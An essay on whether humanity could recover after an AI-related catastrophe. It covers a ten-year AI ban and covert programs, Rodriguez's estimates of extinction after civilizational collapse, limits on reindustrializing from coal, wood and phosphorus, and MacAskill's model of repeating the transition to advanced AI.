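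Governments would also have military reasons to hurry. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024), Cotton-Barratt doubts that a nuclear war would help humanity by stopping it from building dangerous AI. Most technology would survive such a war, and the surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile, with more reason to rush for powerful AI and less interest in being careful. An AI disaster could have a similar effect if countries blamed one another for it.

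### Secret programs during a ban

A government might publicly support a ban and break it in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time other countries would have to respond. At first, a country six months behind a leader that has stopped needs 12 months to catch up. After a two-year pause, it needs only 5.7 months because it has more computing power. Inspectors then have about half as long to find a secret program, even though neither country's visible AI systems have changed.

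Shorter warning times require more intensive monitoring. In Gan's main example, after almost 19 months the monitoring would cost more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to almost 32 months. At the original cost, the limit is 25.5 months if both countries also promise to do safety research and can check that the other is doing it, because cooperation becomes more valuable to them. All of these limits depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration.

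A ten-year ban is far longer than any of them. Gan also considers two equally advanced countries, where a secret program would have to gain a decisive lead. If that lead is the amount of progress that AI makes in the first year of full-speed development, the months a program needs after *d* months of a pause are

12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)).

This gives a warning time of 12 months at the start and 3.9 months after two years. If computing power kept doubling every six months, the warning time would fall to 16 days after five years and about half a day after ten. Inspectors could not respond in half a day, so a ban that lasted ten years would need to limit hardware as well as training. If the disaster had destroyed the chip factories, computing power would not grow and the warning time would stop shrinking.

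There is good reason to doubt that a secret program would get so far. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare to one another. Under *AI 2040*'s plan, a covert project with smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones, but during a complete halt there would be no open projects. If the world's computing power also grew 10,000-fold and 1% of it stayed hidden, that 1% would be 100 times the world's total when the halt began.

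### What could make the second attempt safer

After only ten years, many of the officials and engineers in charge of the second attempt would remember the disaster well, and they could study records of the AI system that failed. People rebuilding after several generations would probably know much less about what had gone wrong. Remembering the disaster would make strict limits on AI easier to defend, but it would not ensure that people learned the right lesson.

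Cotton-Barratt thinks a persistent slowdown of AI would help but that a temporary pause is riskier, because it can make the period afterwards more explosive. He still thinks a well-timed pause could help if leaders used it to reach a common understanding of the dangers. They could also agree to raise the limits on training in small steps, so that ten years of hardware did not become available for training all at once when the ban ended.

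*AI 2040*'s plan includes a way to keep better hardware from fueling a race if the agreement fails. Each country could have a switch that disables its rival's new data centers, or both countries could build their new data centers in third countries, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war. If this worked, it would provide some of the protection that losing chip factories would, while leaving the factories intact. But each government would have to trust that hackers could not use the switch, which might be hard after an AI cyberattack.

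The extra time could be very valuable for safety research. In Gan's scenario, one year of ordinary safety research reduces the danger from all later systems to 36% of what it would have been. Ten years at that rate would remove almost all of the danger, which is hard to believe because the calculation assumes that lessons from early systems protect people fully against much more capable ones.

Gan also considers a case in which early research is less productive and its lessons gradually lose their value. The best time to begin a one-year pause for safety research in that case is about nine months into the 18-month period, when researchers have more capable systems to study. This pause lowers the risk of catastrophe by 48 percentage points. A disaster could strike much earlier, and ten years of work on weak systems might teach people little about strong ones. A ban that also stopped researchers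 from experimenting on existing models would waste much of the decade.

### The cost of ten years' delay

A writer who uses the name Arepo roughly estimates the harm from staying exposed to other dangers during a delay, using the example of an economic depression that sets the world back ten years. Suppose the yearly chance of a major collapse, which would return civilization to an earlier stage of technology, is 0.2%. Ten more years would add about 2% to the chance of a collapse before humanity reached long-run safety. If a collapse would cut the chance of long-run success by 20%, the delay would reduce the future's expected value by 20% of 2%, or about 0.4%.

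Arepo offers these numbers only as a very rough indication, but if they are about right, a modest gain in AI safety could justify the delay. If p₁ is 10%, a 0.4% loss lowers the chance of a good outcome from 90% to 89.64%. The second attempt would make up for this if its risk were about 9.6% instead of 10%.

The loss could be larger after a disaster, when countries might be closer to war. If the annual chance of collapse were 1%, a ten-year delay would reduce expected value by about 1.9%, and p₂ would have to be about 8.2% to make up for it. These losses from waiting are in addition to any change in the danger of AI itself.

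### When would p₂ be higher than p₁?

The most important condition is probably how much computing power developers could use when the ban ended. A large overhang makes most of the other problems worse, because it helps secret programs and gives safety researchers less time to relearn what they have forgotten. If chips kept improving throughout the ban and the agreement then collapsed in a crisis, p₂ would probably be higher than p₁, even if everyone remembered the disaster.

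If chip production stayed low and governments relaxed the ban gradually, p₂ could well be lower. Governments would also need to pay safety researchers throughout the ten years and let them experiment on the most capable existing models under guard. Without that research, a slow restart would still give people more time to react, but they might know less about controlling AI than they did before the disaster.

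## Three collapse scenarios: would the survivors die out?

A disaster much worse than a ten-year halt could leave people without electricity, running water or food in the shops. The survivors would have to stay alive before they could think about building AI again.

Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, imagines three catastrophes and judges how likely each would be to kill everyone within about a generation. She calls the study a first step. She spent at most ten hours on any one part, and only about an hour on some.

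Her verdicts are in words, such as "very unlikely", to which she assigns numerical ranges. Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, quotes the ranges:

| Catastrophe | Survivors at first | Verdict on extinction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of people die, as in a terrible pandemic; infrastructure and climate are unharmed | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely | Below 0.01% |
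| 90% die in a nuclear war that damages infrastructure and causes a nuclear winter | 800 million | Very unlikely | 1% to 10% |
| 99.99% die in a war with nuclear and biological weapons, with severe damage and a temporary climate shock | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely | 10% to 30% |

One sentence in the study calls extinction "fairly likely" after 99.99% of people die, but this is clearly a slip, since the rest of the study says the opposite. Even so, a risk of up to 30% is very high for something described as "fairly unlikely".

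These probabilities apply only if the catastrophe has happened and civilization has collapsed. They exclude a second disaster, extinction after centuries of stagnation, and a lasting dystopia, so they cover only part of *u*, the chance of never recovering. Someone could accept all three verdicts and still doubt that the survivors would ever rebuild industry.

### Leftover supplies and subsistence farming

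Survivors could live on leftover food, fuel and medicine while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. Rodriguez calls this time the "grace period," a term borrowed from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*.

The grace period would be shortest in the scenario with the most survivors. Rodriguez estimates that leftover supplies could support billions of people for several months to a year, though she warns that her sources are poor. But in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), an interview for 80,000 Hours, she says that supermarket food and grain stocks would last only a few days to a couple of weeks if 4 billion people shared them equally.

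On either estimate, there would be far too little for everyone. Sociologists find that people usually cooperate after disasters, but the victims of a hurricane can expect help. Rodriguez expects that after a worldwide collapse, people would fight over supplies until only 10 to 100 million of the 4 billion were left. The supplies might then last the survivors from one year to more than ten.

If only 800,000 people survived the catastrophe itself, even the scarcest supplies would last at least 50 years in theory. Spoilage would limit how long they could be used, but Rodriguez thinks the survivors could live on them for well over a decade.

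After that, people would have to feed themselves, and groups have failed at this before. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt there, although the Inuit lived well in the same region. Rodriguez does not think most survivors would be so helpless. Between 1 and 2 billion people already practice subsistence farming. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest could keep farming, at least 50 million people could still grow their own food.

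Other survivors would have knives, lighters and books. Rodriguez searched a best-selling survival guide for the techniques that could have saved lost explorers, and found almost all of them. The grace period matters so much to her case because these techniques would be much harder to learn while hungry.

A nuclear winter would make farming impossible in many places. In models of a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by 5 to 10°C near the equator and farther south. People could probably still farm in Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in parts of South America and central Africa. Elsewhere, most people would starve unless they could fish or find other food. The cooling would last one to ten years. Rodriguez expects between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people to survive.

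One commenter on the study thinks even 1% is too high an estimate of the chance of extinction in this scenario. The world had about 800 million people in 1750, and yields of some major crops have grown more than sixfold since. Another commenter is less confident, because some crops could tolerate a nuclear winter in the tropics but farmers mostly grow them far from there, so someone would have to transport the seeds after trade had collapsed.

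Radiation would kill more people, but probably not everyone. Rodriguez estimates that fallout from today's American and Russian weapons could be lethal across up to 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. Abandoned nuclear power stations might also melt down, but Australia has only one reactor, and most of the country would be too far from it to suffer much.

### How many people are enough?

A minimum viable population is the smallest group that can avoid dying out. Rodriguez treats 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of men and women, as enough to avoid severe inbreeding. Even 1,000 people would be about one in 8 million of those alive today.

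A smaller group would not necessarily die out. The 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of several genetic diseases. However, a commenter points out that biologists usually expect a minimum viable population to be large enough to survive storms, epidemics and other bad luck too, which would require more people than avoiding genetic problems alone.

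The survivors would also have to live close together. If the 800,000 survivors of the worst scenario were scattered in 80,000 bands of ten, every band would be too small to sustain a population. But the bands would not be very far apart. Rodriguez calculates that if they were evenly spread, each would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another, while groups of 100 would have to search an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area.

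These averages don't account for mountains and oceans. But people would tend to gather at rivers, roads and abandoned cities. They could light fires on hills, repair radios or use cars. Rodriguez thinks leftover petrol would last about five years and diesel ten, though a commenter says petrol goes bad within three to six months.

The bigger danger is that survivors might avoid strangers, which would make sense if a disease had just killed almost everyone they knew. Rodriguez expects some groups to do this for months or years, but thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all do it for a generation. Larger groups can divide up work, and a disease that spreads only between people may die out when they stay apart.

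### The calculation for 8 million survivors

Rodriguez's best argument against extinction is that every group would have to fail. Suppose there are *n* groups, each has a probability *q* of dying out, and no group's fate affects another's. The probability that all of them die out is

qⁿ.

She applies this to 8 million survivors, or one person in a thousand, and makes the very pessimistic assumption that each group has a 99% chance of dying out:

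| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

For example, 0.99 multiplied by itself 800 times is about 0.0003, or 1 in 3,000. The calculation gives a million people the same poor chance of survival as 10,000, which is the only reason larger groups seem to make extinction more likely. Rodriguez does not find equal chances plausible, because a million people would include far more farmers, doctors and mechanics, and almost all of them would have to die for the group to die out.

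She gives lower failure rates for the scenario with 800,000 survivors. If they lived in 80 groups of 10,000, she would put each group's chance of dying out at 90% at most. At that rate, the chance of extinction would be about 1 in 5,000. If they lived in eight groups of 100,000, she would put each group's chance at 80% at most, which would make the chance of extinction 17%.

Her estimate of 10% to 30% fits the calculation with eight large groups, but it is hundreds of times higher than the result with 80 smaller groups. Since she expects survivors to live in small, scattered groups, her estimate presumably includes a large allowance for errors in the calculation. A commenter asked her to explain where the remaining risk comes from, and an explanation would have made the study easier to judge.

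### What if the groups fail together?

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that groups fail independently. Suppose the 800 groups of 10,000 people live in 20 regions, and a drought or epidemic kills either every group in a region or none. That leaves only 20 independent chances of survival. If each region has a 99% chance of failure, the chance of extinction rises from 1 in 3,000 to 82%.

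A danger that threatens the whole world could matter even if it is unlikely. If there is a 5% chance that a lingering pathogen kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, no matter how many groups there are. That is about 150 times the original figure.

Rodriguez acknowledges this problem, since a nuclear winter would affect all groups to some extent and survivors everywhere might be too shocked or distrustful to cooperate. But she thinks the groups would still be fairly independent. If a catastrophe leaves survivors, it has probably affected some places less than others. Without planes and ships, the groups would also have little contact, so a disease or war could not easily spread between them.

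History supports her view of local disasters. Natural disasters killed over 3.5 million people in 1931, their deadliest year in the last century, but that was less than 0.2% of the world's population. A flood in China cannot kill people in Chile, but if a nuclear winter drove all the survivors into one part of Australia, a single disaster or attack could threaten everyone. She thinks such crowding is extremely unlikely.

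Mistakes in her assumptions could also affect every group at once. If farming is much harder to learn than she expects, it will be harder in Chile as well as in New Zealand. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, she says that she is biased toward optimism, and that if she is wrong, it is most likely because survivors were systematically worse at using their advantages than she had predicted. This is a good reason to put the chance of extinction well above the calculated figure for small groups.

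### The tipping point

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, which would mean the deaths of 99.999% to 99.9999% of today's population. She expects this even if the catastrophe does not damage infrastructure or the climate. Such damage would make extinction more likely.

This is a judgement about how vulnerable very small populations are. Under the formula, if 8,000 survivors lived in eight independent groups of 1,000, the chance of extinction would reach 50% only if each group had about a 92% chance of dying out. With 80 groups of 100, each group's chance would have to be about 99%. The tipping point therefore makes sense only if such groups are extremely fragile or likely to die out together.

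No historical case shows exactly where the tipping point is. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, notes that extinction would require events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened, which leaves deep uncertainty. But if Rodriguez is even roughly right, only a narrow range of catastrophes would leave some people alive and still probably lead to extinction.

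### Is the modern world too fragile?

Dartnell, who helped supervise the study, is more pessimistic than Rodriguez about whether civilization would collapse. He thinks it probably would if half the population died, or even fewer. Rodriguez expects food, water and power systems to keep working in at least some regions, and most of the experts she interviewed agreed.

Pessimists mainly argue that modern systems save money by depending on one another. Hospitals that share spare supplies can each keep less in stock, but they all run short if they all need them at once. A chip manufacturer that makes each component in a different factory may have to stop all production when one factory closes. In an experiment Rodriguez describes, people ran imaginary companies that supplied power to ten cities. When they could move spare power between cities, they chose safety margins that made a total failure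 35 times as likely.

David Manheim's fragile world hypothesis extends this worry to technological progress in general. He argues that it may tend to make societies more complex and interdependent, until a fairly ordinary shock can bring them down. The efficiency that makes people richer would also leave them with fewer ways to cope when something failed.

Commenters on the study disagree about whether the death of half the population would cause a total collapse. One finds this hard to believe, because the survivors would need only half as much food and could keep running the best half of the farms and power stations. The Black Death did not reduce food production per survivor. Another thinks workers would stay home to avoid infection, so essential industries could fail long before half the population had died. This worry seems stronger for a disease still spreading than for one that has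 ended.

Manheim's and Dartnell's concerns are good reasons to expect a collapse sooner, and many more deaths, but much weaker reasons to expect extinction. Complex connections can spread a failure across the world, but a collapse would remove those connections. Rodriguez argues in the interview that the survivors would then resemble preindustrial societies, which were isolated enough that one could fail without harming the rest.

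Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, points to problems that would persist after a collapse. Past collapses were regional, and many people could return to simple farming or move away. Survivors of a collapse today would face more destructive weapons and a less stable climate, and fewer of them would know how to produce food. He compares civilization to a ladder whose rungs fall away as people climb it, so that a fall from high enough would be fatal.

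Rodriguez answers the concern about skills fairly well by citing at least 1 billion subsistence farmers, who are still close to the bottom of Kemp's ladder. Her reply about weapons is less convincing. She doubts that people who can barely feed themselves could use weapons of mass destruction, or that such weapons could reach every scattered group. But a commenter points out that some groups might regain access to them before anyone had restored law and order. A partial collapse could be more dangerous in this respect than a total one, because more weapons would still work.

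### Which AI disasters would be like these?

Grilo guesses that an AI catastrophe that kills people would have a one-in-four chance of damaging neither infrastructure nor the climate, a one-in-four chance of damaging both, and a one-in-two chance of damaging only one. He says he is not a forecaster, so these are rough guesses, but they are a reminder that AI could cause very different kinds of collapse.

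A pathogen designed with AI would most resemble the scenario in which half the population dies. It would leave buildings, power stations and farmland undamaged, and isolated places might escape. But an attacker could release the pathogen in many cities at once, or choose one that survives for years in animals. Either would make groups of survivors more likely to fail together, so Rodriguez's estimate of less than 0.01% may be too low for a deliberate attack.

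If an AI attack led to a nuclear war, the result would be like the nuclear winter scenario. The survivors' food supply would be about the same whether a government had started the war on purpose or had mistaken an AI's attack for an enemy's. Stopping the AI would not warm the climate or remove the fallout.

A cyberattack that shut down power and water almost everywhere but killed few people at first would differ from all three scenarios. Nearly 8 billion people would have to share the leftover supplies, so the grace period would be even shorter than if half of them had died. If the systems stayed down, billions might starve. But the engineers would still be alive to make repairs, and many subsistence farmers could go on feeding their families. Extinction therefore seems very unlikely here too, even if the final death toll was much higher than 50%.

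To kill 99.99% of people, an AI would probably have to combine several weapons. A commenter on Rodriguez's study imagines a future war with millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of bioweapon and billions of drones that hunt down survivors, even in bunkers. Such drones would make the fates of surviving groups much less independent, because the same attacker would be looking for all of them. If people stopped the AI before it found everyone, the remaining groups might be in remote places it had not yet reached. Some would probably know how to live without modern supplies, but they might be too far apart to find one another.

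## Industrializing again with less coal and oil

Survivors of a collapse who learned to feed themselves might still never get beyond farming. The astronomer Fred Hoyle argued in *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), as quoted by Today in Science History, that no species could climb from primitive conditions to high technology once the coal, oil and high-grade metal ores were gone. He called the climb "a one-shot affair", in reply to people who thought another intelligent species could take over if humanity failed.

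If Hoyle was right, any collapse that destroyed industry after that point would be unrecoverable, and *u* would be close to 100%. But a lot of coal is still in the ground, and people can replace some of what they have used up.

### Why heat is harder to replace than electricity

Lewis Dartnell is less pessimistic than Hoyle. In a 2015 essay quoted in Gizmodo's *Could Post-Apocalyptic Humans Reboot Civilization Without Fossil Fuels?*, he writes that a society might industrialize without fossil fuels, but that it would be extremely difficult.

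Electricity would be the easier part. Dartnell (2015) suggests in *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* that survivors could connect generators to simple windmills and waterwheels, and later build wind turbines and dams. Electric trains and trams could do much of the work of cars and trucks. Rodriguez mentions a traditional windmill that produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. The average European's way of life takes about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year and the average American's about 90,000, so survivors would need an enormous number of windmills to live as people do now.

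Leftover solar panels would help for a while, but their output falls by about 1% a year, so after a century they would produce a little over a third of their original output. Lall (2015), in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, reports Dartnell's view that new panels would be hard to make from scratch because the process is similar to making computer chips.

Heat is the bigger problem, because making iron, steel, glass, brick, cement and artificial fertilizer takes high temperatures, and most of that heat now comes from coal, gas and oil. Large mirrors can concentrate sunlight, but Dartnell thinks it would be difficult to make a blast furnace hot enough this way, and the method works only in sunny places. He concludes that survivors would mostly have to burn something. Without fossil fuels, that would usually be wood.

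### What wood can do, and how much land it takes

People turn wood into charcoal by heating it with very little air. Rodriguez notes that charcoal burns hotter than coal and pollutes less, and that coal replaced it mainly because coal was easier to get. Companies in Brazil still grow eucalyptus on an industrial scale, turn it into charcoal and use it in blast furnaces to make pig iron, the raw material for steel. So an iron industry can run without coal, but Brazil's companies also have modern machines, roads and customers, which survivors would lack.

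Wood can also power engines. When heated in a device called a gasifier, it gives off a gas that an ordinary engine can burn. IEA Bioenergy (2022) reports that perhaps more than a million vehicles, including tractors, boats and trains, ran on gas from wood, charcoal, peat or coal during the Second World War. *Wood gasification in catastrophes* (Williams, Croft and colleagues, 2025) studies whether modified cars could use wood gas to generate electricity for critical services after a catastrophe disabled the grid.

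The difficulty is growing enough wood. An account of early ironmaking in *Collections* (2020) says it needed an order of magnitude more wood than any other input, including ore. A longer extract from Dartnell's essay, reprinted on a blog as *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), gives some figures. In a climate like Britain's, an acre of broadleaf trees yields four to five tonnes of fuel a year, and fast-growing plants such as willow might yield four times as much. Foresters can coppice some trees, cutting them every five to 15 years and letting them resprout from the stump. A hectare of coppice provides about as much energy each year as five to ten tonnes of coal.

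Britain mined roughly 50 million tons of coal in 1850. At Dartnell's rate, supplying the same energy from coppices would have taken five to ten million hectares, or a quarter to a half of Great Britain. The country also needed land for food, and its growing population needed more food and fuel. Coppicing was already well developed when Britain began to rely on coal, and it expanded greatly with early industry in the 18th and 19th centuries, according to Low-tech Magazine (2020). Better forestry alone would therefore not have been enough to replace coal.

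Dartnell thinks a second industrial revolution would have a better chance in parts of Scandinavia or Canada, which have large forests and fast rivers. According to Long Now's summary, he concludes that the best plan would be to burn wood for heat and use renewable sources for electricity, and that this would work only with a fairly small population.

The population would be small after a collapse but would probably grow again. One commenter on Rodriguez's draft worries that expensive fuel could prevent recovery, not just delay it. If the economy never grew faster than the population, people would stay too poor to invest in industry. This Malthusian trap is the most plausible way that a fuel shortage could make stagnation permanent.

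### How much coal is left?

Survivors could burn coal as well as wood. *Energy Supply and Remaining Resources* puts the world's coal reserves at about 1,000 billion tonnes, enough for 130 years at current rates of use, compared with 60 years for oil and 50 for gas. These rough figures count what companies can extract at today's cost with modern equipment. Much of that coal would be too deep for people with picks and hand pumps to mine.

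But some coal is close to the surface. Rodriguez says the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, an open pit and the largest coal mine in the world, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. *Should we buy coal mines?* gives a figure of 66 million tons a year, which is still more than Britain mined in 1850. Survivors without the mine's huge machines would dig far more slowly, and they might live thousands of miles away. Even so, a single open pit could supply an early industrial country for a long time.

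In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill worries that people will burn the easily reached coal before a collapse and leave too little for the survivors. He has proposed buying a coal mine to keep its coal in the ground. *Should we buy coal mines?*, based on about 50 hours of research, found this mostly impractical. A 20-year lease on the North Antelope Rochelle mine would cost more than $6 billion, including lost royalties and cleanup, and American law does not let a buyer leave coal on federal land unmined.

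To estimate what such a purchase would achieve, a commenter on that analysis guessed that the world uses about 1% of its reserves a year and will eventually leave only 5% of its mineable coal in the ground. By today's figures, that 5% would be about 50 billion tonnes, or a thousand years of output at Britain's 1850 rate. But companies usually mine the easiest coal first, so the last 5% would be the hardest for survivors to reach.

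The commenter also guessed that doubling the fossil fuel left in the ground would reduce the risk of never industrializing again by only a twentieth. They called the calculation "pretty scrappy" and gave no detailed argument for the guess. But if it is about right, most of the risk comes from something other than fuel. They thought research into clean energy would be a better investment than coal mines, since switching to clean energy earlier would leave more fuel of every kind in the ground.

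### Metals, sulfur and phosphorus

Hoyle's point about ores is much weaker than his point about fuel, because people don't destroy metal when they use it. Survivors could take steel, copper and aluminum from abandoned cars and buildings. Iron ore is mostly iron combined with oxygen, which a furnace has to remove, but scrap steel only needs to be melted or reshaped. In the 1980s, a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, and others have since repeated this. Rodriguez expects survivors to eventually need blast furnaces again, but by then they would have had a lot of practice working with metal.

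Leftover parts could save more time than leftover metal. Inventors took 200 to 300 years to make the first precise metal screw thread, which later machines depended on. Someone who found such a screw could use it to make others.

Sulfur would be harder to get than it was during the first industrialization, because miners have already taken most of it from the easily reached volcanic deposits. It is needed to make sulfuric acid, which is used in fertilizer, batteries and many other products. Survivors could get sulfur from pyrite (fool's gold), which is common, but this requires a good knowledge of chemistry, so they would have to learn some things in a different order from their ancestors.

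Phosphorus is a more serious concern because crops can't grow without it, and much of the phosphorus in fertilizer washes off the fields. Rodriguez argues that enough phosphorus remains that shortages would not meaningfully limit farming for several centuries. Arepo disagrees in a comment, pointing out that miners take the easiest deposits first and that most of the phosphorus people have used has ended up in lakes and oceans. He expects survivors to find phosphorus substantially more expensive to get in quantity, though he is less sure about this than about fossil fuels.

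They could both be right, because the world may have plenty of phosphorus for companies with modern mines but much less for people with hand tools. A small population could manage for a long time with manure and crushed bones, as farmers did for centuries. The shortage would matter more once the population had grown and needed high yields to free workers for industry. Rodriguez thinks that farming as good as Britain's before industrialization would let one farm worker support five other people without any modern mining.

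### How long would it take?

In a draft written between October 2019 and April 2020, Rodriguez tried to estimate how long recovery would take. She deliberately assumed that people would lose both industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. This is worse than she expects after most collapses, since many subsistence farmers would probably survive.

She thinks farming would return quickly if the climate allowed it. After the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, people in several separate regions began to farm within a few thousand years of each other. Industry is harder to judge because it has arisen independently only once, in Britain. Some historians think the Roman Empire came close to industrializing. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machines, but its growth later stalled. These cases could mean that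 industry was likely to appear sooner or later, or that Britain had a rare advantage that Rome and China lacked.

Rodriguez uses an exponential distribution, a model in which industry is equally likely to appear in any year, however long people have already waited. If the average wait is *m* years, the chance that industry appears within *t* years is

1 − e^(−t/m).

Her best guess is that industry takes about 10,000 years to appear after farming, with a 90% chance that it takes between 500 and 30,000 years. She says she chose the numbers so that industry would have appeared by now in half of reruns of history. That would make 10,000 years the median, but her interval fits a mean of 10,000 years. With that mean, industry would appear within 10,000 years in 63% of reruns. With a median of 10,000 years, the mean would be about 14,400 years and the interval would run from about 740 to 43,000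 years.

In her pessimistic case, people were lucky to industrialize so soon, and only 10% of reruns of history would have led to industrialization by now. The average wait would then be about 90,000 years.

She next asks how much faster survivors could do it with what their ancestors left behind. She gives a range for each influence:

| Influence | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, minus the loss of natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
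| Books and other surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth, thanks to hygiene and basic medicine | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values, such as the scientific method | 5 to 10 times |
| Dislike of technology after the disaster | 0.9 to 1 times |

Together these make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster, a range that comes from multiplying them, although she says she added them. Her best guess for the wait falls to between 100 and 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess to between 1,000 and 33,000 years.

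Most of the gain comes from her estimate for institutions and values, which she admits is very speculative. Without it, the total effect would be a factor of between 0.5 and 9, so recovery might take longer than the first industrialization. The wait in the pessimistic case could then reach about 165,000 years.

### The chance of recovering before extinction

A long wait matters in this model only because something might kill everyone first. Suppose natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes have a probability *r* of causing extinction in any year. The chance that industry comes first is

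1 / (1 + mr).

Rodriguez mainly uses an extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year and gets a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery. The upper figure is correct for a wait of 100 years. For a wait of 33,000 years, *mr* is about 0.038, so the chance is 96%, not 97%. She seems to have rounded the divisor to 3 when dividing 90,000 years, which gives a wait of 30,000 years. This mistake and the confusion of the mean with the median both have small effects.

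The choice of extinction rate matters more. Her rates come from work by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), who used the time humans have already survived to set upper limits on natural risk. From the 200,000 years that our species has existed, they concluded that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. From the longer history of the genus *Homo*, they concluded that it is probably below 1 in 870,000. The formula gives these chances of recovery:

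| Case | Average wait | Risk of 1 in 870,000 | Risk of 1 in 87,000 | Risk of 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, fastest | 110 years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Best guess, slowest | 3,700 years | 99.6% | 96% | 79% |
| Pessimistic, slowest | 33,000 years | 96% | 72% | 30% |
| The same without the gain from institutions | 165,000 years | 84% | 34% | 8% |

The last column probably greatly overstates the risk, because it uses an upper limit as the estimate. The record of the whole genus may understate the risk, since several human species died out during that time and survivors of a collapse might be fewer and less widely spread than people were for most of history.

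Several commenters think even Rodriguez's short waits are too long. One estimates about 100 years to reach something like ancient Athens and another 100 to rebuild industry, because people would know which inventions were possible and have diagrams for building them. Another expects most collapsed societies to regain technology from well into the 20th century within ten years. Arepo calls that forecast incredibly optimistic because people have already used so much of the cheap fuel. The 200-year estimate is more believable, since the hardest part of the first industrialization was probably discovering what to build.

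A larger problem is that the model assumes industry will always return if people survive long enough. If there is a 5% chance that a society without cheap coal can never industrialize, the chance of recovery can't be above 95%, however low the risk from asteroids is. Rodriguez treats the loss of resources as changing the speed of recovery, but Hoyle argues that it would prevent recovery altogether, and Dartnell leaves that possibility open. Rodriguez's figure of 97% to 99.99% is therefore the chance of recovery if industry is still possible.

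### Why Rodriguez now thinks stagnation is likelier

Rodriguez published the draft more than two years after she stopped working on it, and warned that some parts are probably substantially wrong. Other researchers she had shared it with were building on it, and she wanted people to be able to check her work. She now thinks lasting stagnation is somewhat more likely than the draft suggests, but gives no new number.

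Her main reason is extreme climate change. If the world became hot enough, farming might be much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years. This would undermine the step in her model that she is most confident about, which is that farming returns within years.

MacAskill seems less worried about heat. *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (Schliesser, 2022) quotes him as saying that warming of seven to ten degrees would do enormous harm in the tropics, but that it is hard to see how it could directly cause civilization to collapse. The two views are compatible because a rich society can breed new crops, irrigate fields and ship food from cooler places, while people starting again would have to farm in the heat without that help.

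Fuel shortages and extreme warming would also tend to occur together, because burning coal causes both. If civilization collapsed after people had burned nearly all the coal, survivors might have trouble growing food and trees just when they needed wood most.

### What an AI disaster would change

An AI disaster in the next ten years would leave most of the coal. At today's rate of use, people would have burned about 8% of current reserves by then. Fuel would be a greater concern if AI first caused a long economic boom. The following figures assume reserves of 130 years at today's rate and no new discoveries:

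| Time until the collapse | Coal left if use stays the same | Coal left if use grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 92% | 91% |
| 30 years | 77% | 63% |
| 50 years | 62% | 13% |

However, a boom does not have to use coal. If AI helped people develop cheap solar or nuclear power, survivors could inherit more coal than they would have without AI. But their ancestors' power stations might be too advanced for them to repair.

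Recovery would depend at least as much on what the disaster destroyed. A pandemic caused with AI would leave mines, machines and libraries intact, the kind of collapse Dartnell's *The Knowledge* assumes. A nuclear war would destroy many cities, but Rodriguez counts about 900,000 libraries in countries without nuclear weapons. Around 80,000 of these are in countries that have very dry regions and are unlikely to be in such a war, and books in dry places can last for centuries.

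A cyberattack that damaged no buildings might still destroy a lot of technical knowledge. Engineers keep many of their designs and manuals on computers, and modern mining machines may not run without working software. If AI had taken over much of the skilled work, fewer people would know how to do it. Printed books would preserve the basics of chemistry and engineering, but they are a poor substitute for experience. The designer Thomas Thwaites once tried to make a toaster from raw materials. He could consult libraries and experts, but Long Now reports that the toaster worked for only thirty seconds.

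People have also lost useful skills despite having examples in front of them. Builders largely stopped making concrete after the fall of Rome and did not master it again until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing. Rodriguez thinks printed books make such losses much less likely now. But small groups may forget skills they can't practice. Most students learn a difficult skill less well than their teacher, and a small group has few exceptional students to make up for that loss.

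Survivors of an AI disaster might also reject the technology they blamed for it. Rodriguez doubts this would stop recovery, because every group would have to reject technology permanently to prevent it, and any group that didn't would gain an advantage. She points out that when 26 countries banned genetically modified crops, others kept growing them. Survivors who feared AI would have little reason to give up steel, tractors or antibiotics. They might ban computers for several generations, which would delay full recovery but could give them more time before they faced the dangers of advanced AI again.

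## Losing a century: MacAskill's model of repeating the transition to advanced AI

Suppose a company builds a superintelligent AI that does what people want. Twenty years later, a war ruins civilization and destroys the AI. The survivors' descendants would rebuild industry, reinvent computers and eventually develop superintelligence again. In a draft from December 2025, William MacAskill argues that this would expose humanity to the dangers of advanced AI a second time.

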